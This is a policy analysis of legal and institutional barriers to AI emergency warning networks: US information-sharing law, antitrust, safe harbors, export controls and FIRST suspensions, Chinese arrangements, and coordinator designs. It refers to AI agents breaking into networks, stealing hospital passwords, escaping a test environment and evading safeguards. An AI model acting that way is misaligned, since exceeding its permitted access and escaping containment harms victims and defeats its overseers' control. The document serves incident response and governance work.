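When a company suspects that its AI agent has broken into somebody else's network, its engineers may want to warn the victim at once while its lawyers advise them to wait. A warning could look like collusion with a competitor, become evidence in a lawsuit or move the company's share price. It could also reveal a trade secret, a customer's data or information the government wants withheld. US law reduces some of these risks when the warning concerns hacking, but offers much less protection when an agent causes harm in other ways.

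### The 2015 law and its many expiry dates

The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies share indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government, even where another US law would forbid it. Courts must dismiss any lawsuit brought against a company merely for sharing this information properly. Under the U.S. Code, companies have no duty to share anything or to warn others about what they receive.

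Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* describes the short extensions that followed. Another extended the law until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law again.

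A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants to add a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats take over the committee in January. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead it, has co-sponsored a bill to extend the law to 2035, so a long renewal looks more likely next year.

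The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That would be a bigger problem for AI, where most of the necessary relationships do not exist yet.

Companies send cyber threat indicators to the government through an automated system that Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech, calls "a failure from the get-go" in Global Finance's *Cybersecurity Data Sharing Faces Liability Deadline* (2026). Outside participants fell from 304 in late 2022 to fewer than 90 in 2024, and one company supplied 89% of the data. But the law also protects companies that contact each other directly, and that protection would be more useful in an AI emergency than the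 automated system.

### Talking to competitors

An engineer at one AI developer might want to ask a rival's security team whether it has seen an agent behave in a similar way, but the developer's lawyer may object on antitrust grounds. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case, even if unfounded, can deter companies from cooperating on safety. Anthropic asked US regulators for clearer guidance in 2024.

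Companies have had less guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not yet released a draft, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*.

The 2015 law already exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange indicators of a cybersecurity threat or help investigate or contain one. The exemption, set out in the U.S. Code, does not allow them to swap customer lists, prices or competitive plans, or to organise a boycott.

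If three cloud providers held a call during an emergency and agreed to cut off the same customer, that customer could accuse them of violating the ban on boycotts. The providers would be safer if they shared the evidence and each decided separately whether to act. Their lawyers could write this into a standard procedure beforehand.

The exemption covers some AI problems less clearly. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that existing antitrust protections do not necessarily cover information about attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. Daniel thinks the 2015 law's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to add attacks such as distillation. CEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants a much broader antitrust exemption that would include everyday faults such as hallucinations, but an emergency network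 does not need one that broad.

### Warnings that become evidence

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details help other companies prevent a repeat, but they also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor build a case. Mary Alexander Myers, a lawyer at Jones Day, told Global Finance that a company should assume regulators, litigants and insurers could obtain anything it shares.

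An engineer who knows this may write as little as possible, or send every message through a lawyer to try to keep it confidential. The victim might then receive a note about "unusual activity" that omits the server name it needs.

The 2015 law only partly solves this problem:

- It blocks lawsuits over the act of sharing, but a hospital can still sue over the break-in itself.
- A company that gives indicators to the federal government does not lose legal privilege, the right to keep communications with its lawyers out of court. The law contains no matching promise for what it gives another company.
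- Regulators may not use the indicators against a company's "lawful activities", but a developer whose agent has broken into a hospital can't be sure that its conduct was lawful.
- Prosecutors may use them in cases of computer fraud.

The protection from lawsuits also depends on where a company sends the information. If it emails the government or fills in a web form, the message generally has to go through the Department of Homeland Security to be protected. The president can choose another agency to run a second system, but the law excludes the Defense Department and the NSA. If AI incident reports go straight to the Pentagon under the White House's planned system, companies may not get the protection. According to CISA (2024) guidance, permission to share applies even where protection from lawsuits does not, so a company could send the report legally and still be sued for it.

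The simplest remedy is to leave fault out of the first warning. At that point, a victim needs server names, times and a list of passwords to replace, not an account of which manager dismissed an alert.

### Shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were already listed, but Anthropic depends much more on its AI models, so a serious incident could have a larger effect on its share price.

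Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 give a listed company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after it decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The rules concern the company's own systems, so damage that its AI agent does elsewhere might not require this filing. The company would still have to avoid misleading investors.

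A company's lawyer might discourage staff from calling an incident serious until they are sure it is. Private warnings are also risky, because the people who receive them could trade on the news. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so if Anthropic warned their security teams, those teams would have to avoid sharing the warning with colleagues who manage the investments.

An emergency network's membership terms could deal with most of this by requiring recipients to keep warnings confidential and not trade on them. The SEC's rule against giving important news to selected investors exempts disclosures to people who have expressly agreed to keep the news confidential.

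### Trade secrets and customers' data

A developer's logs can reveal how it tests an unreleased model. Under the 2015 law, a developer that gives indicators to the federal government keeps its trade secret rights, and agencies must withhold the indicators from freedom-of-information requests. A developer that shares them with a rival relies largely on confidentiality agreements to protect its secrets. Gekker and colleagues recommend research on how to anonymise, combine and restrict access to incident data. In the first hours, a developer can avoid most of the risk by sending only indicators, which seldom show how a model works.

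Customers' data is harder to separate because the logs that link an agent to an account may contain the customer's name, instructions and files. Companies have to remove personal information unrelated to the threat, which takes time. The 2015 law also leaves contracts intact, so a cloud provider that promised never to disclose a customer's data might face a claim for breach of contract. As an American law, it cannot override European privacy rules.

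Cloud providers and developers could add a contract clause allowing limited disclosure in an emergency. In advance, they could also prepare and test software that automatically removes personal details.

### Government secrecy, CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 law gives no immunity to anyone who mishandles classified information. Suppose an intelligence agency gives a developer's security chief a classified warning that a foreign state is running a stolen copy of the developer's model. The security chief could not pass this on to a cloud provider whose staff lack security clearance, even if the copy were running on that provider's machines. The agency could solve this by preparing an unclassified version that contains the indicators but not how it obtained them. Clearing a few people at each important company in advance would also help.

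Officials and companies also need somewhere to discuss weaknesses in private. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) provided this for government agencies and the operators of services such as power and water. The Trump administration abolished it in March 2025. Industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

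Its replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived in July 2026. CISA runs it and chooses the members of its councils, which can cover one industry, several industries or a region. The government set it up for two years and can renew it. The official notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, exempts it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a law that normally requires public notice of meetings.

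Critics say ANCHOR-CI lacks CIPAC's protection from liability. Errol Weiss, security chief at the hospital industry's information-sharing center, said companies had "counted on the legal protections" in the old system to speak candidly. Jennifer Lyn Walker of the water industry's center was also concerned about the missing protections and the two-year term.

It is unclear how much legal protection companies have lost. A former CISA official writes in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that CIPAC's main legal advantage was its exemption from the advisory committee law, an exemption ANCHOR-CI keeps. The official adds that people often wrongly believe this exemption also shields records from freedom-of-information requests. But companies that believe they are unprotected will say less, even if they are wrong.

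The former official suggests that ANCHOR-CI could include a council on AI threats. The council could settle questions of secrecy and contracts before an emergency, but as an advisory body, it would be poorly suited to handling the emergency itself.

### Do these protections cover control incidents?

The 2015 law can cover a control incident with no outside attacker, but only if the agent threatens the security of a computer system or its data. Under the U.S. Code (2024), a cybersecurity threat is broadly anything done with a computer system that could lead to "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a system or its data, for example by exposing, altering or blocking them. The definition does not require a human attacker or a hostile motive. It seems strained to read "effort" as something only a person can make when an agent has stolen passwords, though a lawyer could argue for that reading.

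| Event | Does the 2015 law cover warnings about it? |
|---|---|
| Agents break into another company's systems, as at Hugging Face | Very probably, whoever was running them |
| An agent escapes a test environment through a software flaw | Probably, because indicators include flaws and ways of defeating security controls |
| An agent with valid access makes a payment nobody requested | Doubtful, because it may not have harmed the system's security |
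| An agent sends police a false tip through a public form | Probably not |

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that the law covers information about AI only if it qualifies as an indicator or a defensive measure. The playbook also excludes "AI safety topics", such as risks to human life, and tells companies to handle those through their own procedures.

The law may not cover a company's account of its own mistakes, even when it covers the indicators. In July, it would have covered the name of OpenAI's server but might not have covered an explanation of why staff had let the test continue. That explanation could have helped others judge whether more agents were about to escape.

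ANCHOR-CI's councils could discuss either kind of incident in private, but the critics' complaint about liability would apply to both.

### When the company caused the harm

Even with legal protection, a company has an interest in protecting itself. The company with the best evidence may have caused the emergency. It could delay by insisting on certainty before it warns anyone, or understate the harm by investigating only part of what happened. It could also blame a supplier's faulty software or the victim's weak security, and the accusation might be partly true.

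Independent investigators can help if the company does not control what they examine. GovAI observes that voluntary investigations of recent AI incidents produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. OpenAI, for example, chose which dates its outside reviewers examined. An investigation usually takes weeks, so responders also need ways to check a company's account on the first night of an emergency.

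They can do this only if the evidence survives. The federal guidance of October 2026 advises developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did, as Hoefer describes. As soon as an alarm sounds, a developer could also send an independent coordinator a digital fingerprint of its logs, which is a short code calculated from their contents. The code reveals nothing about the logs, but it will no longer match if anyone later changes them. It cannot show that the logs were complete to begin with.

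Other companies' evidence can fill that gap. A cloud provider and the victim each have their own record of an agent's connections. If both send their records to the coordinator before seeing the developer's account, the developer will find it much harder to leave something out.

### Should a company warn now or wait 72 hours?

GovAI wants governments to try out safe harbors, which are rules that protect a company from certain legal consequences if the company meets set conditions. Such a rule could change a company's decision about whether to speak openly during an emergency.

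On a Friday night, a developer's staff see signs that one of its agents has stolen passwords from a group of hospitals. They think there is a 50% chance that the agent is responsible. If it is, a warning that night would limit the harm to $2 million, while waiting 72 hours to be sure would let it grow to $20 million.

Without protection, warning others costs a company more on average than waiting. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its agent is responsible. If the company gives a warning and the agent is responsible, it pays $2 million in compensation and another $10 million because plaintiffs use the warning against it. If the agent is not responsible, the false alarm costs $4 million in lost business. The expected cost of warning is therefore $8 million. If the company waits, it pays $20 million only if the agent is responsible and someone traces the harm to it. The chance of being traced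 when the agent is responsible is 40%, so the expected cost of waiting is 50% × 40% × $20 million, or $4 million.

Now suppose that nobody may use a warning given promptly as evidence, and that recipients must keep it confidential. The extra legal cost then falls from $10 million to $2 million, and the cost of a false alarm falls to $1 million. The average cost of warning is then $2.5 million.

| | Warn that night | Wait 72 hours |
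|---|---|---|
| Company's expected cost without protection | $8 million | $4 million |
| Company's expected cost with protection | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| Expected harm to the hospitals | $1 million | $10 million |

With the protection, warning the hospitals early is cheaper for the company as well as better for the hospitals. Better evidence could also make warning cheaper than waiting. If other companies' records raised the chance of tracing the agent to 90%, waiting would cost the company $9 million, which is more than it would cost to warn the hospitals without protection.

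### When a safe harbor becomes immunity

The main objection to safe harbors is that they could let companies escape responsibility. If the rule in the example also cancelled the $2 million in compensation, the hospitals would bear the loss, and the developer would have less reason to secure its next test. A careless company could send a vague report within the deadline and claim protection for everything that followed.

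A narrower rule would protect the warning but not the conduct behind it. The hospitals could still sue, using the preserved logs and their own records. They might struggle to find the right evidence without the warning, so the rule should require the developer to give them the technical facts in exchange for protection. The developer should also lose the protection if it hides or destroys evidence, or fails to correct a mistake it discovers.

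These conditions have to be exact. A US antitrust law shows the problem with vague conditions. It reduces the damages that a member of a price-fixing cartel must pay if the company confesses and gives victims "timely" and "satisfactory cooperation". PYMNTS's *Congress Misses Opportunity to Bolster Flagging Cartel Enforcement through Whistleblowers* notes that a judge decides whether the company has met these terms only at the end of the case. An AI developer's lawyer could not rely on such a promise during an emergency. A deadline of 24 hours from the first credible sign, with a short list of what the warning must contain, would be much easier to follow.

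IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests legal safe harbors, but also describes an incentive that would not affect victims' rights. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to influence a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

An American safe harbor also would not bind courts in other countries. If the hospitals were in Brazil, a Brazilian court might still admit the warning as evidence. Members of an international network could promise not to use one another's warnings in lawsuits, but that promise would not bind patients or prosecutors.

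## Can such a network include Chinese firms and companies outside the leading few?

An emergency network could admit many Chinese companies, as FIRST has done, but US export controls might keep out some of the companies it most needed. In 2019, FIRST suspended the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei because of these controls. It also suspended Russian and Belarusian teams after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

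To see why membership matters, suppose a criminal downloads a Chinese open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it as agents on machines rented from a French hosting company. The agents break into hospitals in Brazil and Kenya. When the French company cuts them off, they move to an American cloud. The two hosts can shut down their machines, but only the hospitals know which addresses the attack is coming from. The Chinese developer can't shut the agents down, though its engineers may recognise the model's behaviour and know how to disrupt it.

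A Chinese developer could do much more if the agents were using a model on its own servers. Chinese cloud providers also rent out machines abroad. Yet all six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American, and so are the companies that signed the White House Accord.

### How politics reached FIRST

Huawei's security team joined FIRST in 2010. In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to the company without a licence. FIRST is a North Carolina non-profit and must follow US law. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2019), it was unclear whether the attack information that FIRST's members share could count as a restricted export.

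FIRST suspended Huawei that September, but said it regretted the decision and would work with Huawei and the Commerce Department to resolve the problem. FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reports that Huawei lost access to members' discussions of threats and to an automated system for sharing malware information. TechNode (2019) warned that this could put Huawei's many users at risk. TechNode also listed Alibaba among FIRST's members, so the problem was Huawei's legal status rather than its nationality.

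FIRST acknowledged in its *Annual Report 2019-2020* that export restrictions and sanctions had forced it to suspend "teams in good standing". Huawei does not seem to have returned. TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams, still listed it as a former FIRST member in November 2025. TF-CSIRT itself refused Huawei accreditation in 2020 and 2024. Meanwhile, Huawei had joined the networks that serve Africa and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

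The suspensions in 2022 affected many more teams. TF-CSIRT suspended RU-CERT, a long-established Russian team, on 28 February, four days after the invasion. FIRST suspended Russian teams in March. CovertAction Magazine, which is hostile to FIRST, names eight, including the teams of the central bank and the security company Kaspersky, and indicates that Belarus followed. The range of teams suggests that nationality mattered more than anything an individual team had done, although some of their owners were also under Western sanctions.

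Kaspersky objected that FIRST had called "the fundamental principle of trust" into question (Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022)). It had a point, because a suspended team may still hold evidence that others need. But other members also had to trust that Russian teams would not pass their findings to a government at war, which those teams could hardly guarantee.

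It is unclear whether any of the teams has regained its full rights. In July 2026, Ransomware.live's *23 CSIRTs / CERTs in Russian Federation* still listed FIRST as the source of contact details for the same eight teams, but a suspended team could remain on a contact list.

By contrast, ICANN, which coordinates domain names and is also an American non-profit, rejected a Ukrainian request in March 2022 to act against Russia's part of the internet, saying that its mission did not include sanctions or punishment (Saalman, in *Developments in governance of cyberspace*). Being based in the United States therefore does not always prevent an organisation from staying neutral. But ICANN's decision did not require it to give Russian companies confidential information, and an emergency network exists to share such information among its members.

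### Which contacts survived?

The United States and Russia revived a communication line between their national response teams in 2021, according to PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*. Relations between their police forces were also improving. In January 2022, Russia arrested 14 alleged members of two ransomware groups after American requests. Some observers thought Russia was trying to soften the US response to its coming invasion of Ukraine, but the arrests showed that rivals could cooperate against criminals.

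Much of this soon stopped. Interfax (2025) quotes Oleg Khramov, a senior Russian security official, as saying that cooperation against cybercriminals stopped in 2022 but could resume if Washington wanted it. Digital Watch's *US diplomat* reports that Washington closed the only bilateral cybersecurity channel on 7 April. Nathaniel Fick, the US cyber ambassador, later said that the two countries were still in contact but did not explain how. It is unclear whether the response teams could still call each other.

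TF-CSIRT's directory still lists addresses and office hours for RU-CERT and Huawei, although one is suspended and the other is unaccredited. An AI emergency network could similarly keep a team's emergency number after ending its access to confidential messages.

### China's own arrangements

China has planned for AI emergencies through its existing disaster system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems.

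China's national response team, CNCERT, helped write the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework with TC260, a government standards committee. The framework's 2025 version added preventing loss of control to its principles and called for wider agreement on how to tackle that risk together.

TC260 issued a more practical guide for providers of generative AI services in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follows the four phases of China's emergency law:

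- **Prevention and preparedness:** companies make plans and invest in their ability to respond.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** they watch for incidents continuously, preferably with software that checks what goes into and comes out of a model.
- **Response and rescue:** they act quickly to contain the problem.
- **Recovery and reconstruction:** they assess how well they responded.

The guide covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. It may be less useful for an agent that escapes from an internal test, because it is written for services that companies provide to users.

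Seventeen Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more companies signed an updated version in 2025. They promised to test models throughout their use and to fix security flaws promptly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also notes that none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety framework they promised. Five of the other Seoul signatories had not published theirs either.

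China's system faced a modest test in early 2026, when companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. CNCERT warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that attackers could take over the agent. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor it and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

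These agencies were able to issue warnings and restrict software, but the episode did not require them to work with foreign companies to trace a fast-moving attack. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near-misses, which suggests such exercises are not yet routine for AI.

Chinese companies are at least discussing international incident response. Experts from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the developer MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), along with researchers from Cambridge and the French group SaferAI. The November report calls for joint responses to incidents and better coordination on open models. Its contributors did not commit their employers to anything, so it shows interest more than readiness to help in an emergency.

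### What could legally cross the border?

Export controls and secrecy laws restrict some kinds of information much more than others. The table is a rough guide for a responder dealing with a company on the other side.

| Information | Main obstacle in US law | Main obstacle in Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| A public warning | Usually none, because export controls exempt published information | Usually none, unless officials treat the details as secret |
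| A server address or file signature | Probably none, but a company on the Entity List creates doubt | Usually none, though the surrounding logs may contain personal or protected data |
| An unpublished software flaw | May need a licence if the recipient is on the Entity List | A 2021 rule allows disclosure to the product's foreign maker but not to other foreign organisations |
| Intelligence about the attacker | Only the government can release classified material | Only the government can release state secrets |

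Other technical bodies have used the exemption for published information. IETF LLC, the organisation behind many internet standards, cites the exemption in *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* to explain how it would comply with the rules on Huawei. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* reports that the engineering association stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers, then readmitted them after the US government confirmed that the controls did not apply to its publications. An emergency network could not rely on the exemption so easily, because it would need to send some warnings privately.

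### One worldwide body

A single network could include any competent team but limit what members send through it. Members could use it to exchange emergency contacts, server addresses, file signatures and requests to suspend an account, but not model weights, test methods or detailed descriptions of unpatched flaws.

This would be the fastest arrangement for the hospitals in Brazil and Kenya, because their national teams could reach an American cloud provider and a Chinese developer through the same list. It would also build on existing relationships, since CNCERT joined FIRST in 2002.

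The main difficulty is the Entity List. In January 2025, the United States added Z.ai to it, whose model Hugging Face used to investigate the July intrusion. A network with American members could therefore face the same question about Z.ai that FIRST faced about Huawei. Moving the network's headquarters to Switzerland would not solve this, because its American members would still have to follow US law.

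US restrictions could also affect a member because of who owns it. In September 2025, the US government extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies on its restricted lists, then suspended the change, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). If such a rule applied, the network would have to check who owned each member, including members outside China.

Individual licences are unlikely to help. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2025 Annual Report* says the US government granted only 16 new licences for companies on the list between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, all for unusual situations such as closing operations in sanctioned countries. A general exemption for emergency warnings would be more useful. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Permits Sharing of Controlled Technology with Huawei* (2020) describes a precedent, a rule that allows companies to share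 certain technology with Huawei while developing technical standards. That rule came 13 months after Huawei was listed, so an AI network would need its exemption before an emergency.

Limiting the content would also make some incidents harder to solve. Engineers might need to discuss how an agent had evaded a safeguard, but a developer would be reluctant to explain this to hundreds of teams in rival countries. The engineers would need a smaller group for that conversation.

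### Two networks with a few contact points

The United States and its allies could instead have one network and China another, with a few people on each side authorised to contact the other. Members of each network could discuss unpatched flaws and the behaviour of unreleased models more freely among themselves, subject to their own countries' secrecy and competition laws. The authorised contacts would pass server addresses, warnings and requests for help between the networks.

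Something similar is already developing in cybersecurity. Besides Huawei's move to other networks, the Russian company Positive Technologies has joined the network of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which then covered teams from 27 countries, according to Zawya. Such networks could also help connect China and the West, because many of their members have good relations with both.

This arrangement would add a step to every case involving both Chinese and foreign companies. A French host with a question for a Chinese developer about an agent would have to send it through two contact points, whose staff might not understand it or might remove a detail that later proved important. The contact points would still need clear rules about content, because sending a warning through CNCERT would not make it lawful to give controlled technology to a company on an export-control list.

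A few contact points would also be easy to close in a political crisis, and smaller countries might feel pressure to choose a side. The arrangement would be awkward for Hugging Face, which distributes both Chinese and Western models and might need to contact developers in both networks within the same hour.

### National networks linked through governments

Some countries would prefer companies to report only to their own government, which would deal with other governments. Russia already relies heavily on links between governments. TASS quotes Khramov as saying that Russia has signed 21 intergovernmental agreements on information security. Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization also exchange indicators and hold annual training.

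Of the three arrangements, only this one is suited to exchanging intelligence, because governments can declassify intelligence or share it under a treaty. They can also authorise exports and order companies in their own countries to act. The US–China channel agreed in September 2026 could therefore carry information that companies could not lawfully send each other.

However, a government that does not understand a technical question may pass it on badly or decide that it is not urgent. Hugging Face and OpenAI finally established whose agents were responsible by asking each other follow-up questions, which companies could not do under this arrangement. A country without an agreement might get no answer. The collapse of US–Russian cooperation in 2022 shows how quickly a dispute over something else can close such links.

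One worldwide list with strictly limited content seems the best starting point, because the most urgent information is also the least legally sensitive. Smaller networks would still be needed for confidential analysis, and governments for intelligence, but a hospital should be able to warn the company that controls the machines without waiting for either.

### Who would speak for everyone else?

Larger companies could easily dominate the network, but small developers, people who modify open-weight models and countries without a frontier developer would all depend on it. These groups need a say in its rules and a way to contact it during an emergency.

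An association could represent small developers when the network sets its rules, but not during an incident. A small developer should therefore be able to register an emergency contact without going through full admission or gaining access to everyone's confidential messages.

Open-weight communities are harder to represent because thousands of people publish modified models, some anonymously, and nobody can speak for all of them. A hosting platform can remove a model but has its own commercial interests. A non-profit could provide a more neutral contact for widely used open models, much as the Apache Software Foundation did for the volunteers who maintained Log4j.

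Many governments also lack the basic arrangements for taking part. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The sample does not represent the whole world, but countries outside it may well be less prepared.

FIRST has a programme that helps teams from developing economies join. In 2020, it accepted teams from Albania, Bolivia, Cameroon, Mozambique, North Macedonia and Vanuatu. An AI network could offer similar help, including training and someone to call overnight. It could also reserve board seats for countries without frontier developers, since their hospitals and banks would be as exposed as anyone else's.

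Accountability is difficult because a private network normally answers to its members. People harmed in an AI emergency may not be members, and most have no vote over the companies involved. Giving every response team one vote, as FIRST's original rules did, would stop developers from controlling the network. But developers might then share less, because teams that had never built a model could outvote them on who sees the information they share.

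Putting the network under the United Nations would give more governments a say, but a UN body could exclude the companies that have the evidence. In 2022, Russia blocked 27 non-governmental organisations, including a group representing 150 technology companies, from UN talks on cybersecurity. Saalman thinks Russia and China objected to outsiders in the talks partly because Ukraine had appealed to companies for help against Russia.

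A private network would need less public authority if it could only connect its members and circulate their requests, leaving each company or government to decide whether to act. It should still publish its rules, accept complaints from victims and let outsiders review its work. If it suspends a member, it should give its reasons, set a date to reconsider, and keep that member's emergency number available in the meantime.

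## How would a working network be built, and what would it do hour by hour?

An emergency network needs people who can receive a warning, judge it and act on it at any hour. Since 2024, researchers have published several designs that divide this work differently between companies and governments.

### Who receives, decides and acts?

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting that a model has become dangerous. Whoever discovers the danger (the "finder") reports it to a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The finder could be one of the developer's own testers or an outside researcher. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", which include government agencies, AI developers and cloud providers.

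In their example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council, which advises the president, while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure so that operators can fix them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks do little damage.

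This works because nobody has used the dangerous ability yet. If an agent were already inside a hospital's network, responders would have only hours to act. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. An emergency desk would need more people, since it takes about five to staff one position around the clock.

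Somani and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND, give developers more of the responsibility. They want developers to write escalation rules for a loss of control, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments would agree on a definition of loss of control, consider requiring reports and coordinate better with other countries. This leaves the first decisions with the people who can act fastest, but the main recommendations do not include a central office that a victim could call about an unidentified agent.

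*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would work together if prevention failed. Companies have little reason to fix this themselves, because a developer that pays for standby staff or promises to slow down in a crisis bears the cost of a benefit everyone shares. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments based on climate change, players had to pool enough money to avert a disaster, and cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

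Mengesha's remedy is for a public authority to run a registry of plans. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then spot conflicts, such as a developer's plan that relies on a cloud provider cutting off a customer within an hour when the provider's own plan allows a day.

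Companies could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met. A company could protect its bond by describing those conditions so vaguely that nobody could prove they had been met. Mengesha proposes discouraging this by scoring the plans and rewarding good ones, perhaps with access to government contracts.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts to AI the rules that governments imposed on banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, including in tests. In one of its two layers, a government clearinghouse would send reports to working groups on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a prepared playbook and could take extreme cases to the National Security Council. Developers' technical staff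 could join a group but would have to step aside when it considers their own company.

The other layer applies before anything goes wrong. It requires more testing and tighter isolation for models that score badly on three measures. One measure estimates potential damage by multiplying a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, the last two rated from 0 to 1. A model trained with 100 units of compute and rated 0.8 for autonomy would score 0.8 in a sealed test, where its reach is 0.01. If it got onto the internet and its reach rose to 0.5, it would score 40. The formula makes a sealed model look almost harmless until the seal fails, as OpenAI's did in July. Mehta anticipates this and sets a minimum reach for the most capable models.

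| Design | Who receives reports | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues | A coordinator, preferably in government | The coordinator sorts reports, and agencies lead the follow-up | Agencies, developers, cloud providers and others |
| Somani and colleagues | Developers, and governments if reporting becomes compulsory | Mainly developers, under rules they write in advance | Mainly developers |
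| Mengesha | A public authority, which receives plans instead of alerts | Each participant, in advance | Each participant, when its own conditions are met |
| Mehta | A government clearinghouse | Working groups independent of the company concerned | Developers and agencies, following playbooks |

These designs would work better together than separately. If a coordinator alerts people to an incident before they have agreed what to do, they will lose time, and plans filed in advance are useless if nobody learns that an incident has begun.

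The two designs with a government coordinator fit an international emergency less well. O'Brien and colleagues left other countries' reporting systems out of their study. Mehta proposes that each country run its own coordinator and recognise the others' reports, which could delay a warning from a foreign hospital. Mehta also warns that a government could use the reports to spy on companies' capabilities or punish those it disliked. An international network would therefore do better with a coordinator outside government, as long as governments were members and could take over certain decisions.

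Mehta's rule that developers step aside also needs a limit in an emergency. A developer should not judge how serious its own incident is, but it may be the only organisation able to stop the agents, so it should stay on the call and answer questions while others set the severity level.

### What CISA's exercise tested

In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an imaginary event instead of carrying it out. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, discussing a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that some participants came from foreign or international government offices.

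SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* lists the exercise's main aims: to find opportunities to share information, assess the participants' response procedures and identify improvements. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that the agency was also establishing a "lexicon" with AI companies that were new to this kind of cooperation.

CISA did not disclose the scenario, which is normal for such exercises. But a scheduled meeting at an office can't test whether a company would answer a call at 3 am, or whether the person who answered could suspend a model. The exercise was also small. Two months earlier, more than 2,200 people took part in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX*, a national exercise about an attack on cloud services.

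CISA used the June exercise to help write a playbook, which it promised by the end of 2024 and published in January 2025. It changed the title from the planned AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook to the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The new title suits the contents, since the playbook does not cover AI safety.

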